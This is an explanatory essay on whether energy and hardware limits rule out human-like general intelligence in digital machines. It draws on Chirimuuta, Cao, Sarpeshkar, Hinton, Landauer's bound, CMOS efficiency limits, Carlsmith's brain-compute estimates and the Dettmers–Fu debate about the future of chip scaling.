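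Digital computers have to keep some physical processes from interfering with others. For example, engineers must prevent a chip's temperature from affecting its voltages so much that a 0 could be read as a 1, and the fans they use to do this consume energy. Brains faced no evolutionary pressure to separate physical processes in this way. Most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy. Neurons use spikes, which take more energy, where a signal has to travel far or arrive at a precise time.

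### The chemistry of thinking

Cao (2022) provides the most detailed evidence for the third step. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao argues that evolution has thoroughly entangled the brain's information processing with its metabolism. Adenosine, for example, is a building block of the fuel that cells run on, but it also accumulates in the brain while a person is awake and makes them sleepy. The related molecule guanosine has some of the same effects on neurons, but not all, so a replacement for a neuron would have to distinguish between the two.

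Nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes, is one of the chemicals that drift between unconnected neurons. Star-shaped cells called astrocytes surround neurons and help regulate the connections between them. Experiments on fruit flies have shown that astrocytes also directly control some behaviour, including the startle response, although biologists once thought they only supported neurons.

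Simulating all this molecule by molecule would take an enormous amount of computation. Cao points to how much is needed to simulate two proteins interacting for less than a millisecond. A typical simulation of this kind advances in steps of about two millionths of a billionth of a second, updating every atom at each step, so a full millisecond takes some 500 billion steps.

The philosopher Paul Thagard, whom Chirimuuta cites as a forerunner, argued in 2022 that processing information takes energy and that the amount depends on the material. So even if thinking is computation, it might not be feasible to do the same computation without neurons. Thagard is right that a theory of minds should not ignore energy. But his argument shows only that changing the material changes the energy needed. It leaves open whether the new amount would be too high.

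### What precision costs

Chirimuuta bases her comparison of analogue and digital machines on the work of Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who studied the resources each kind of computation needs at different levels of precision.

Addition shows why analogue computing can require so little hardware. If two electric currents flow into the same wire, the current in that wire is their sum, so no extra circuitry is needed to add them. A digital circuit needs a couple of hundred transistors to add two eight-bit numbers.

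The trouble with the wire is noise. The random motion of heat disturbs every voltage, and in a circuit that stores its signal as charge on a capacitor, the typical size of the disturbance is

noise ≈ √(*kT*/*C*)

where *k* is a constant of nature, *T* is the temperature and *C* is the size of the capacitor. One more bit of precision means distinguishing twice as many levels, so the noise has to halve. Because of the square root, that takes a capacitor four times as large and about four times the energy. A digital adder can gain a bit by adding one more small circuit.

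Suppose an analogue addition with four bits of precision uses one unit of energy, and a digital one uses ten units per bit. These numbers are invented, but they show the general pattern.

| Precision | Levels to distinguish | Analogue cost | Digital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 16 | 1 | 40 |
| 6 bits | 64 | 16 | 60 |
| 8 bits | 256 | 256 | 80 |
| 12 bits | 4,096 | 65,536 | 120 |

Analogue computation needs far fewer resources than digital at four bits of precision but is impractical at twelve, and the two need the same resources at some point between seven and eight bits. Trained neural networks often work well with numbers of eight bits or fewer, so analogue chips might suit them.

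Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, concluded that the most efficient design combines analog and digital computation, spreading the information over many wires that each have only modest precision. In the example above, three wires with four bits each could carry a twelve-bit number using three units, plus whatever is needed to coordinate the wires and clean up the signals. He thought the brain probably works this way, and that this helps explain how it can run on about 12 watts.

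This result supports Chirimuuta's claim that digital machines are inefficient, but it fits less well with the idea that an efficient brain would exploit everything its material offers. In a mixed design, part of the system is built to ignore small differences so that errors don't build up. Spiking has a similar effect, since a neuron either fires or doesn't. Chirimuuta accepts that noise limits how much of the material's behaviour a brain can use, but the more of that behaviour a brain has to ignore, the less a copy would have to reproduce.

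Sarpeshkar also tried to match a piece of biology in silicon. The cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals, handles sounds whose intensities differ by a factor of a trillion, using an estimated few tens of microwatts. *Efficient precise computation with noisy components* (Sarpeshkar, 1997) describes an analogue electronic cochlea that handled a factor of a million on less than half a milliwatt. The ear was clearly better, but the silicon version did a good part of the job without living cells, using perhaps ten or twenty times the power.

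### What digital machines get for their energy

The drawbacks of digital hardware may be worth accepting. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop modern neural networks, accepts that digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. But he points out that exactly the same model can run on different machines. If one machine breaks, its owners can load the model's weights onto another and lose nothing.

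Identical copies of a model can also share what they learn. Suppose three copies study different documents, and one of the model's weights is 0.50. The first copy computes a change of +0.04 from its documents, the second +0.02, and the third −0.03. The average change is +0.01, so every copy sets the weight to 0.51 and benefits from all three sets of documents. With thousands of copies and billions of weights, a model can learn very quickly this way. Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

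Analogue machines that exploit the quirks of their own components can't copy learned changes directly from one to another, because a change that improves one machine might spoil another whose components behave slightly differently. Hinton calls such machines mortal, because their knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. An old machine can pass on what it has learned only by having a new one imitate its outputs, which is slow. People can't copy knowledge directly between brains either, so they spend years at school.

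Digital machines can also use backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. According to Hinton, it scales up much better than any learning procedure found so far for analogue hardware. He concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge. That is plausible for the total amount of knowledge acquired, though people learn many skills from far fewer examples than machines do.

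Hinton's account weakens the resource argument. Chirimuuta infers from evolution's economical use of resources that medium independence isn't worth the resources it requires. But evolution had no way to copy one animal's brain into another, so it could never have gained the main benefit of medium independence. Engineers can copy a digital system from one machine to another, and this benefit may justify using much more electricity.

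### How much detail does a machine need?

Engineers can also use far more energy than an animal can. Chirimuuta quotes a comparison between the brain's 17 watts and the two megawatts of a large computing cluster, which is about 120,000 times as much. An animal with a two-megawatt brain would have to eat as much as 20,000 people, so natural selection would rule it out. A large company can pay to power a cluster that uses that much. So the resource argument explains very well why brains use so little energy, but it doesn't show that intelligent machines must do the same.

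Chirimuuta could reply that even megawatts of power are far too little if a machine has to simulate the brain's chemistry in detail. This is her best point, and its strength depends on how much of that detail matters for intelligence.

In 2018 Anton Arkhipov and colleagues at the Allen Institute built a detailed model of 45,000 neurons in one layer of a mouse's visual cortex and compared its responses to images with those of real mice. When they replaced the detailed neurons with extremely simple ones, the model still did reasonably well on many of the measurements, although it matched the experiments less closely. Chirimuuta cites the result as surprisingly good and treats how much detail a model needs as an open question. The result is encouraging for those who think intelligence does not depend on the brain's material, but responding to images is a small part of what a cortex does, and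 the researchers did not test whether the simple neurons could learn as a mouse does.

A simulation can also include more detail than simple neurons without modeling individual atoms. A program can represent the adenosine around a cell as a single number, its concentration, and update it as the cell uses energy. Where a process involves so few molecules that chance matters, the program can count them and change the count at random with the right odds. Both methods take far less computation than following every atom. Researchers could test, one circuit at a time, whether they are accurate enough for learning, mood and attention.

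The brain's reliability suggests that many of its details don't matter. Its cells constantly replace their proteins, its temperature varies, and no two people have the same wiring, yet nearly everyone learns to talk. Chirimuuta herself made a similar point in 2018, in a passage Cao quotes. She compared the important patterns in a living system to the spiral of a tornado, which keeps its shape while the air in it changes. If the brain has such patterns, a description of them would leave out much of its chemistry. Cao is less sure that anyone will find descriptions of this kind that also fit a different material.

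The philosopher Zoe Drayson gave a different defense of medium independence in 2025. She argued that computation in neurons is as medium independent as computation in electronics, because to compute is to carry out a formal system, and a formal system isn't made of anything. She considers it obvious that the properties of neurons affect how the brain computes, just as the properties of silicon affect how a laptop does.

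Chirimuuta has two replies. First, engineers designed digital computers to carry out formal systems, but the brain didn't evolve for that purpose, and a scientist's mathematical model of the brain doesn't show that the brain itself follows a formal system. Second, even if it does, the claim that a machine could think is empty if the machine isn't feasible to build, for example because it would need a data centre "the size of Asia".

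Both philosophers may be right, since Drayson's claim is about what computation is and Chirimuuta's is about what people have the resources to build. The argument from simulating the brain doesn't depend on Drayson's claim, but people could run the simulation only if they had the resources for it.

### Human-like and alien intelligence

Chirimuuta's conclusion is also limited to human-like general intelligence, by which she means a full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, in a machine that works approximately as the brain does. She allows that digital neural networks may have, now or in the future, an "alien form" of information processing that people might want to call intelligence.

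If the question is what a machine can do, a form of intelligence unlike ours would be enough. A phone navigates by satellite, without copying the way a homing pigeon uses the sun and the earth's magnetic field to find its loft.

Cao points out that an answer can be medium independent even if the process that produced it is not. An answer is the same whether a machine speaks it or displays it on a screen, but it doesn't follow, as people sometimes claim, that problem-solving can't depend on its material. She is right, and this matters for theories of the mind. But the definition of general intelligence used here concerns performance, so a different process that gave equally good answers soon enough would count.

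Cao's doubts are mostly about reproducing everything a brain does in ordinary life. She describes herself as "agnostic, or even optimistic" about very specific abilities tested in restricted conditions, and she mentions the striking success of artificial networks at some of them. Large language models have since come to handle a much broader range of tasks without copying the brain, though this doesn't refute the claim about human-like intelligence in Chirimuuta's sense.

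### The promise of neuromorphic hardware

If digital chips turn out to use too much energy, engineers could make hardware that is more like a brain. The University of Edinburgh's *How the mechanics of our brains could supercharge AI* describes the work of Themis Prodromakis, who designs neuromorphic hardware. He hopes it will greatly reduce AI's energy use, and it might also suit spacecraft and devices that connect to the brain.

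Some of this work tries to reduce the resources that precise analogue computing requires. Joshua Yang's team at the University of Southern California has developed a type of circuit that uses low-precision analogue devices to do high-precision calculations. Yang told USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, that it was "orders of magnitude" more efficient than the digital approach, with similar precision. He was assessing his own team's invention, but if such circuits work on a large scale, engineers could achieve some of the brain's energy efficiency without using brain cells.

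Chirimuuta expects neuromorphic chips to save energy but not to produce human-like intelligence. Most are made of conventional silicon, and all imitate the brain's electrical signals while leaving out the chemical ones. A few researchers have tried materials closer to biology, such as membranes with channels like those that let charged particles into a neuron. Organic electronic devices often need little power, but they tend to run slowly, vary from one to the next and wear out.

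She thinks the only feasible route to human-like general intelligence is to build with living cells, though she considers this technically unrealistic for now. In 2022, researchers in Melbourne took a small step in this direction by connecting about 800,000 living neurons in a dish to a simple version of the video game Pong. The neurons got slightly better at the game within minutes, though ordinary computer programs had been playing Pong well for years.

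The resource argument most needs an estimate of how much computation it would take to simulate the chemical as well as the electrical signals in a single neural circuit, and Chirimuuta acknowledges that nobody has made one yet. Better chips and more power stations might eventually supply a thousand times the computation that a simple electrical model takes. But if the simulation took a billion billion times as much, no digital machine could copy a brain that way, and engineers would have to rely on methods that leave out most of the chemistry.

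## Energy, memory and the limits of chips

A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, while a single high-end AI chip can use 700. Physics sets a minimum for the energy a digital machine needs, and engineers can measure what chips use today. But estimates of the computation needed to do a brain's work differ by a factor of ten thousand or more, so nobody knows how far chips lag behind the brain.

### The least energy it takes to erase a bit

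In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum energy for erasing a bit. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and the machine resets it to 0. Afterwards, nobody can tell from the cell which value it held before. The laws of physics don't let that information vanish altogether, so it passes into the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which means that the cell gives off heat. The amount of heat is at least

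*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is a constant of nature, about 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, this comes to about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. A machine with the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase at most

20 / (2.9 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

Landauer's bound applies only to steps that lose information. An AND gate loses information because three different pairs of inputs give the output 0, while a NOT gate loses none because its input can be worked out from its output. In principle, engineers could build a whole computer from reversible steps, which lose no information, and the bound would not limit it. But reversible circuits are very hard to build, and ordinary processors don't use them.

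### Why chips use so much more

Nearly all processors are CMOS chips, which represent 0s and 1s by electric charge and lose most of that charge's energy as heat whenever a switch changes. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how much more energy-efficient such chips could get. It starts from Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, which does about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers at 700 watts, or about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. Each operation uses about 250 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

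Some of the extra energy makes the chip reliable. In a simple model, if the energy barrier protecting a bit is *n* times Landauer's minimum, each thermal fluctuation has about a 2^(−*n*) chance of flipping the bit. With *n* = 1 the chance is one half, so the bit is useless. With *n* = 10 it is about one in a thousand, and with *n* = 100 about one in 10^30. Ho and colleagues put the practical minimum for each switch between 10 and 350 times Landauer's minimum.

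An operation also takes many switches. A very simple circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in any one step. A real chip needs many more to schedule its work and handle different kinds of number. It also has to charge the wires between the transistors, so the energy for one operation is roughly

*E* = *sQ* + *wCLV*²

Here *s* is the number of switches, *Q* is the heat lost in each, *w* is the number of wires, *L* is their average length, *V* is the voltage, and *C* is the charge a metre of wire holds per volt.

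Nobody knows the best values that engineers could achieve, so Ho and colleagues drew each one at random from a plausible range and repeated the calculation many times. The typical result was about 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. Results within one standard deviation ranged from about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's.

Since 2000, the efficiency of computers has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years. But Ho and colleagues left out reversible chips, chips that signal with light, and chips that compute inside their memory. All could be digital, so the limit applies to one technology rather than to digital hardware in general.

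### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

Arithmetic is now one of the least energy-intensive things a chip does. The table gives rough figures in picojoules (trillionths of a joule) from Ho and colleagues.

| Step | Energy |
|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers | 0.15 pJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 pJ |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1–10 pJ |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 pJ |

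Reading a 16-bit number from main memory takes 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it.

The wires are mostly to blame. Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, but a centimetre of wire still has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads, as it did in 2007. Charging it to 0.7 volts takes

½ × 2 × 10^−12 × 0.7² ≈ 0.5 pJ

which is over three times the energy of the arithmetic, to send a single bit one centimetre. Distance costs time as well. Light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of the H100's clock, and signals in a chip are slower, so a large memory cannot all be close to the circuits that use it.

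Chips save time and energy by using each number they fetch as many times as possible. Suppose a language model has 70 billion weights of one byte each and runs on a chip that can read 3 trillion bytes and do 10^15 operations a second (roughly an H100). To produce one token, the chip has to read every weight, which takes about 23 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.14 milliseconds, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time. If the chip serves 100 users at once, it can use each weight 100 times per reading, and the arithmetic circuits are busy for 14 of the 23 milliseconds.

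### How much does a brain compute?

For half a century, people have blamed disappointing AI on weak computers. Albanie's *Reflections on 2025* describes a 1976 essay in which Hans Moravec compared the human optic nerve with the computers then available at Stanford. He estimated that the optic nerve performs about ten billion edge-detection operations a second, over a million times what the computers could do, and called the shortage of computing power "a major distorting influence in current work".

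In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the brain can do, given the right software. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy.

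He gave most weight to a method that counts the signals between neurons:

1. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. Each one passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals in all.
3. Modelling the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP.
4. The total is therefore between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

A program would also have to work out when each of about 10^11 neurons fires. Carlsmith allowed between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for this, which gives the same range. He thought learning would probably fit within it too. He expected the brain's other signals, including many of its chemical ones, to add little, because they tend to be slower, less precise or less common. Chirimuuta's argument about the brain's chemistry casts doubt on this last assumption.

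Another method is to start from a part of the brain whose work a program can already approximate. One image-recognition network needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify a photograph, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Suppose this task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, the visual cortex is 1–10% of the brain, and a network would need 100 times as much computation to match people fully. The whole brain would then need between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith admits that some of these inputs are "very made-up". Similar estimates based on the retina range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

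Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, also covers two ways to estimate the brain's computing power, one based on energy and the other on communication. If every FLOP erased just one bit, Landauer's bound would allow 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on the brain's 20 watts. With current designs for multiplying numbers, it would allow about 10^19 FLOP/s. Neither figure is a strict limit on the brain, whose operations may be nothing like FLOPs. Comparing how fast signals travel around the brain's network with how fast they travel in supercomputers gives estimates of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

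Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and gave a less than 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He warned that the evidence was inconclusive and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

#### Critics on both sides

Some neuroscientists would give a higher estimate. One based on a very detailed model of a single neuron, itself a deep neural network, is about 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But that figure depends on how much computation this particular model needs, and another way of imitating a neuron may need less.

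*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) argues that Carlsmith's range is too high and that 10^14 FLOP/s is more than enough. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. Copying a brain neuron by neuron may be wasteful in the same way. The essay gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to imitate it perfectly in real time on a 3-gigahertz computer, which is a thousand times as fast, although imitations good enough for playing the games had run on 25-megahertz computers in the 1990s.

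This is a good reason to think a machine could need much less computation than a faithful simulation, but it doesn't show how much less. The programmers who took shortcuts knew how the console worked, and nobody understands the brain nearly as well.

### Brains and chips compared

Whether a brain or a chip performs more computation per joule depends on the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. The table assumes that the brain uses 20 watts and that the chips always run at full capacity. The last column uses Ho and colleagues' typical limit for CMOS chips.

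| Brain's computation | Per joule | More efficient | Power needed with H100s | Power needed at the CMOS limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^11 | H100, by a factor of 3 | 7 W | 0.03 W |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^13 | Brain, by a factor of 36 | 710 W | 3.4 W |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 | Brain, by a factor of 3,600 | 71 kW | 340 W |

The H100, a 2023 chip, is already more energy-efficient than the brain if the low estimate of the brain's efficiency is right, but under the high estimate the brain is about 17 times as efficient as CMOS chips are ever likely to be. Newer chips do somewhat more computation per joule than the H100, but not enough to change these conclusions.

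Even the high estimate looks affordable. Ho and colleagues report that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and might last five years, and that American factories paid about 10 cents for a kilowatt-hour. One chip therefore costs about 70 cents an hour, plus 7 cents for electricity. A machine that needed 10^17 FLOP/s would use 100 chips. Excluding cooling and buildings, it would cost about $75 an hour, less than many lawyers charge. A machine that needed 10^21 FLOP/s would use a million chips, which would cost $30 billion.

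These comparisons make the chips look better than they are, because they count only arithmetic. If a simulated brain had to fetch one byte from main memory for each signal at a synapse, then at 10^15 signals a second, reading the memory would take 40,000 watts, even if the arithmetic took only 150. A real brain stores each connection strength in the synapse that uses it, so it doesn't have to fetch it from a separate memory. Storage is also a problem for chips, since at one byte per synapse, a brain's connection strengths would fill the memory of between 1,250 and 12,500 H100s, which hold 80 billion bytes each. According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have enough memory to store the roughly 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's wiring at every time step.

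A machine might not need one number per synapse, though. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* estimates that everything a person has learned comes to at most about 100 billion bits, or one bit for every thousand synapses. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a good gaming graphics card.

Creating an intelligent program may also take far more computation than running one. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took a billion times as much. By the essay's estimate, the ratio of training to running computation is about ten million times lower for brains than for today's language models, and its author has no good explanation for this. If programs could learn with as little computation as children do, training would be much less of an obstacle.

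### Dettmers's argument

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, develops ways to run large models on cheaper hardware. In December 2025, Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, argued that people who expect general intelligence soon treat computing as an abstract idea and forget that it is physical. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To do anything useful, a chip must bring information together from different places, and moving it gets more expensive relative to arithmetic as transistors shrink.
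2. Graphics chips stopped giving much better performance for their price around 2018. Later gains came from improvements that designers could make only once.
3. Steady progress in AI requires exponentially growing resources.
4. Better chips used to pay for that growth, but they no longer can.
5. So there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".
6. General intelligence must include physical work, and robots will take over little of it.
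7. Therefore general intelligence, as people usually imagine it, will not happen.

Dettmers illustrates the difficulty of moving information with a processor's cache, a small store of data held close to it. The levels of cache use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data is further away. He says memory now takes up almost all the area of a chip. Designers could easily add more arithmetic circuits, but the memory could not supply them with data fast enough. He also thinks better software won't help much, because the transformer already combines nearby and distant information almost as efficiently as is physically possible.

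Dettmers lists the main improvements in chips so far: 16-bit arithmetic, circuits specialised for neural network calculations, faster memory stacked beside the processor, better ways of moving data around the chip, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 made numbers easier to store and multiply, but there are few bits left to remove. He expects only better memory and packaging from now on. Connecting chips more efficiently would also help, but he thinks those gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

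**Linear progress at exponential cost.** Suppose, for illustration, that each extra ten points on a test takes ten times as much computation. If computation becomes ten times cheaper between gains, each gain costs the same. If chips stop improving, the next three gains cost 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much as the last one. Dettmers thinks this pattern appears in research generally, because ideas in the same field overlap and later ones mostly refine earlier ones. He compares it to particle physics, where increasingly expensive experiments have left the biggest questions open.

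Dettmers says people in Silicon Valley leave physical tasks out of their definition of general intelligence, although physical work makes up the largest part of the economy. Robots could learn such tasks much as language models learn language, but collecting the data is too expensive. Factories already have specialised machines, and he doubts most people need a robot to unload the dishwasher, a two-minute job.

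Ho and colleagues' figures strongly support what Dettmers says about moving data, but not his claim that chips can no longer improve much, since they leave room for a 207-fold gain in efficiency. However, this is an estimate of what physics allows, and engineers may not get close to it. Ho and colleagues mention an industry forecast in which transistor spacing shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

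His point about physical work depends on how he defines general intelligence. If it is defined by cognitive tasks, a paralysed person can be as generally intelligent as anyone else. The price of training data for robots does not depend on whether their processors are digital.

Dettmers also says that human brains cannot get any bigger. A pregnant woman has to feed two brains, and he thinks her gut could not absorb enough food if they were larger. Even if he is right, this limit does not apply to data centres.

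### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied in a post called "Yes, AGI Can Happen". He is also a vice-president of Together AI, a company that sells computing services for AI and so has an interest in the answer. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case:

- The best training runs use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and models in everyday use often manage less than 10%.
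- Today's models are a lagging indicator, because companies trained them on older chips. Clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had yet to show what they could do.
- Models are already useful for difficult work, including writing the low-level programs that make graphics chips run faster, with people guiding them.

Fu's figures show that chips could do much more without any new physics, but the gain from using idle capacity is also limited. Going from 20% use to the maximum of 100% would multiply the useful arithmetic by five, which would add only seven points in the invented example above. Much of the idle time also comes from waiting for data, which is Dettmers's complaint. Better software can reduce the waiting, for example by using each weight more often, but it cannot remove it all.

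The two men debated their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast, in the episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). They disagreed about how much room for improvement remained, but agreed that AI agents had become very useful. The same month, Dettmers wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. So he expects AI to change a great deal of work, even though he thinks general intelligence is out of reach.

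### What happened in 2026

Dettmers had found the gains from scaling in 2025 unimpressive and forecast that they would last only until the end of 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, showed no sign of a slowdown by September 2026. GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scored 167, a rise of about 16 points a year. This was slightly above the trend of 14 points a year that Epoch AI had measured since September 2024. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and METR's time horizons also rose sharply.

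The index can't separate the gain due to more computation from the gain due to better methods. If better methods produced most of the gain, Dettmers could be right about scaling and still wrong about where AI progress was heading.

Spending grew much faster than the index. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025. Scores rose steadily while budgets grew fast, as Dettmers's third premise predicts, though much of the money pays for serving customers rather than training better models. Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks that models can finish, have been doubling every few months, so the same progress looks exponential on that scale.

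Budgets can't grow at this rate for long. If the four companies' spending grew 77% a year for another five years, it would reach about $12.6 trillion in 2031, more than the current annual output of any country except the United States and China. Well before then, progress would have to slow down or come from cheaper computation or better methods.

The supply of power has kept up so far. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, which is about as much power as 47 million human brains use. If all of it went to H100s running at full load, it could power about 13,000 machines, each performing 10^17 FLOP/s.

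HotHardware reported that Nvidia began shipping its Vera Rubin generation of chips in August. This is weak evidence against Dettmers, because he had allowed for faster memory and better packaging. Much better performance on real work for the same money and electricity would be stronger evidence.

### Expensive progress and impossible progress

If Dettmers is right about chips, they will stop improving in 2027, and companies will stop building larger data centres soon afterwards. AI progress would then probably slow, but the existing chips would keep working, and researchers could keep looking for better programs to run on them. If someone found a program in 2040 that needed 10^17 FLOP/s to be as generally intelligent as a person, a hundred H100s from 2023 could do the arithmetic.

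Energy would keep digital machines below general intelligence only if every suitable program needed more computation than people could ever power. At Ho and colleagues' typical limit on energy efficiency, a one-gigawatt data centre could do about 3 × 10^23 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, roughly 300 times the 10^21 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought a machine was unlikely to need. Memory could lower the practical figure a great deal, but the margin is large.

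Simulating the brain's chemistry in detail might be an exception. A simple electrical model takes 10^15 FLOP/s. If a chemical simulation took 10^18 times as much, even chips at the CMOS limit would need about 3 × 10^18 watts to run one brain at normal speed, around twenty times the power of all the sunlight reaching the earth.
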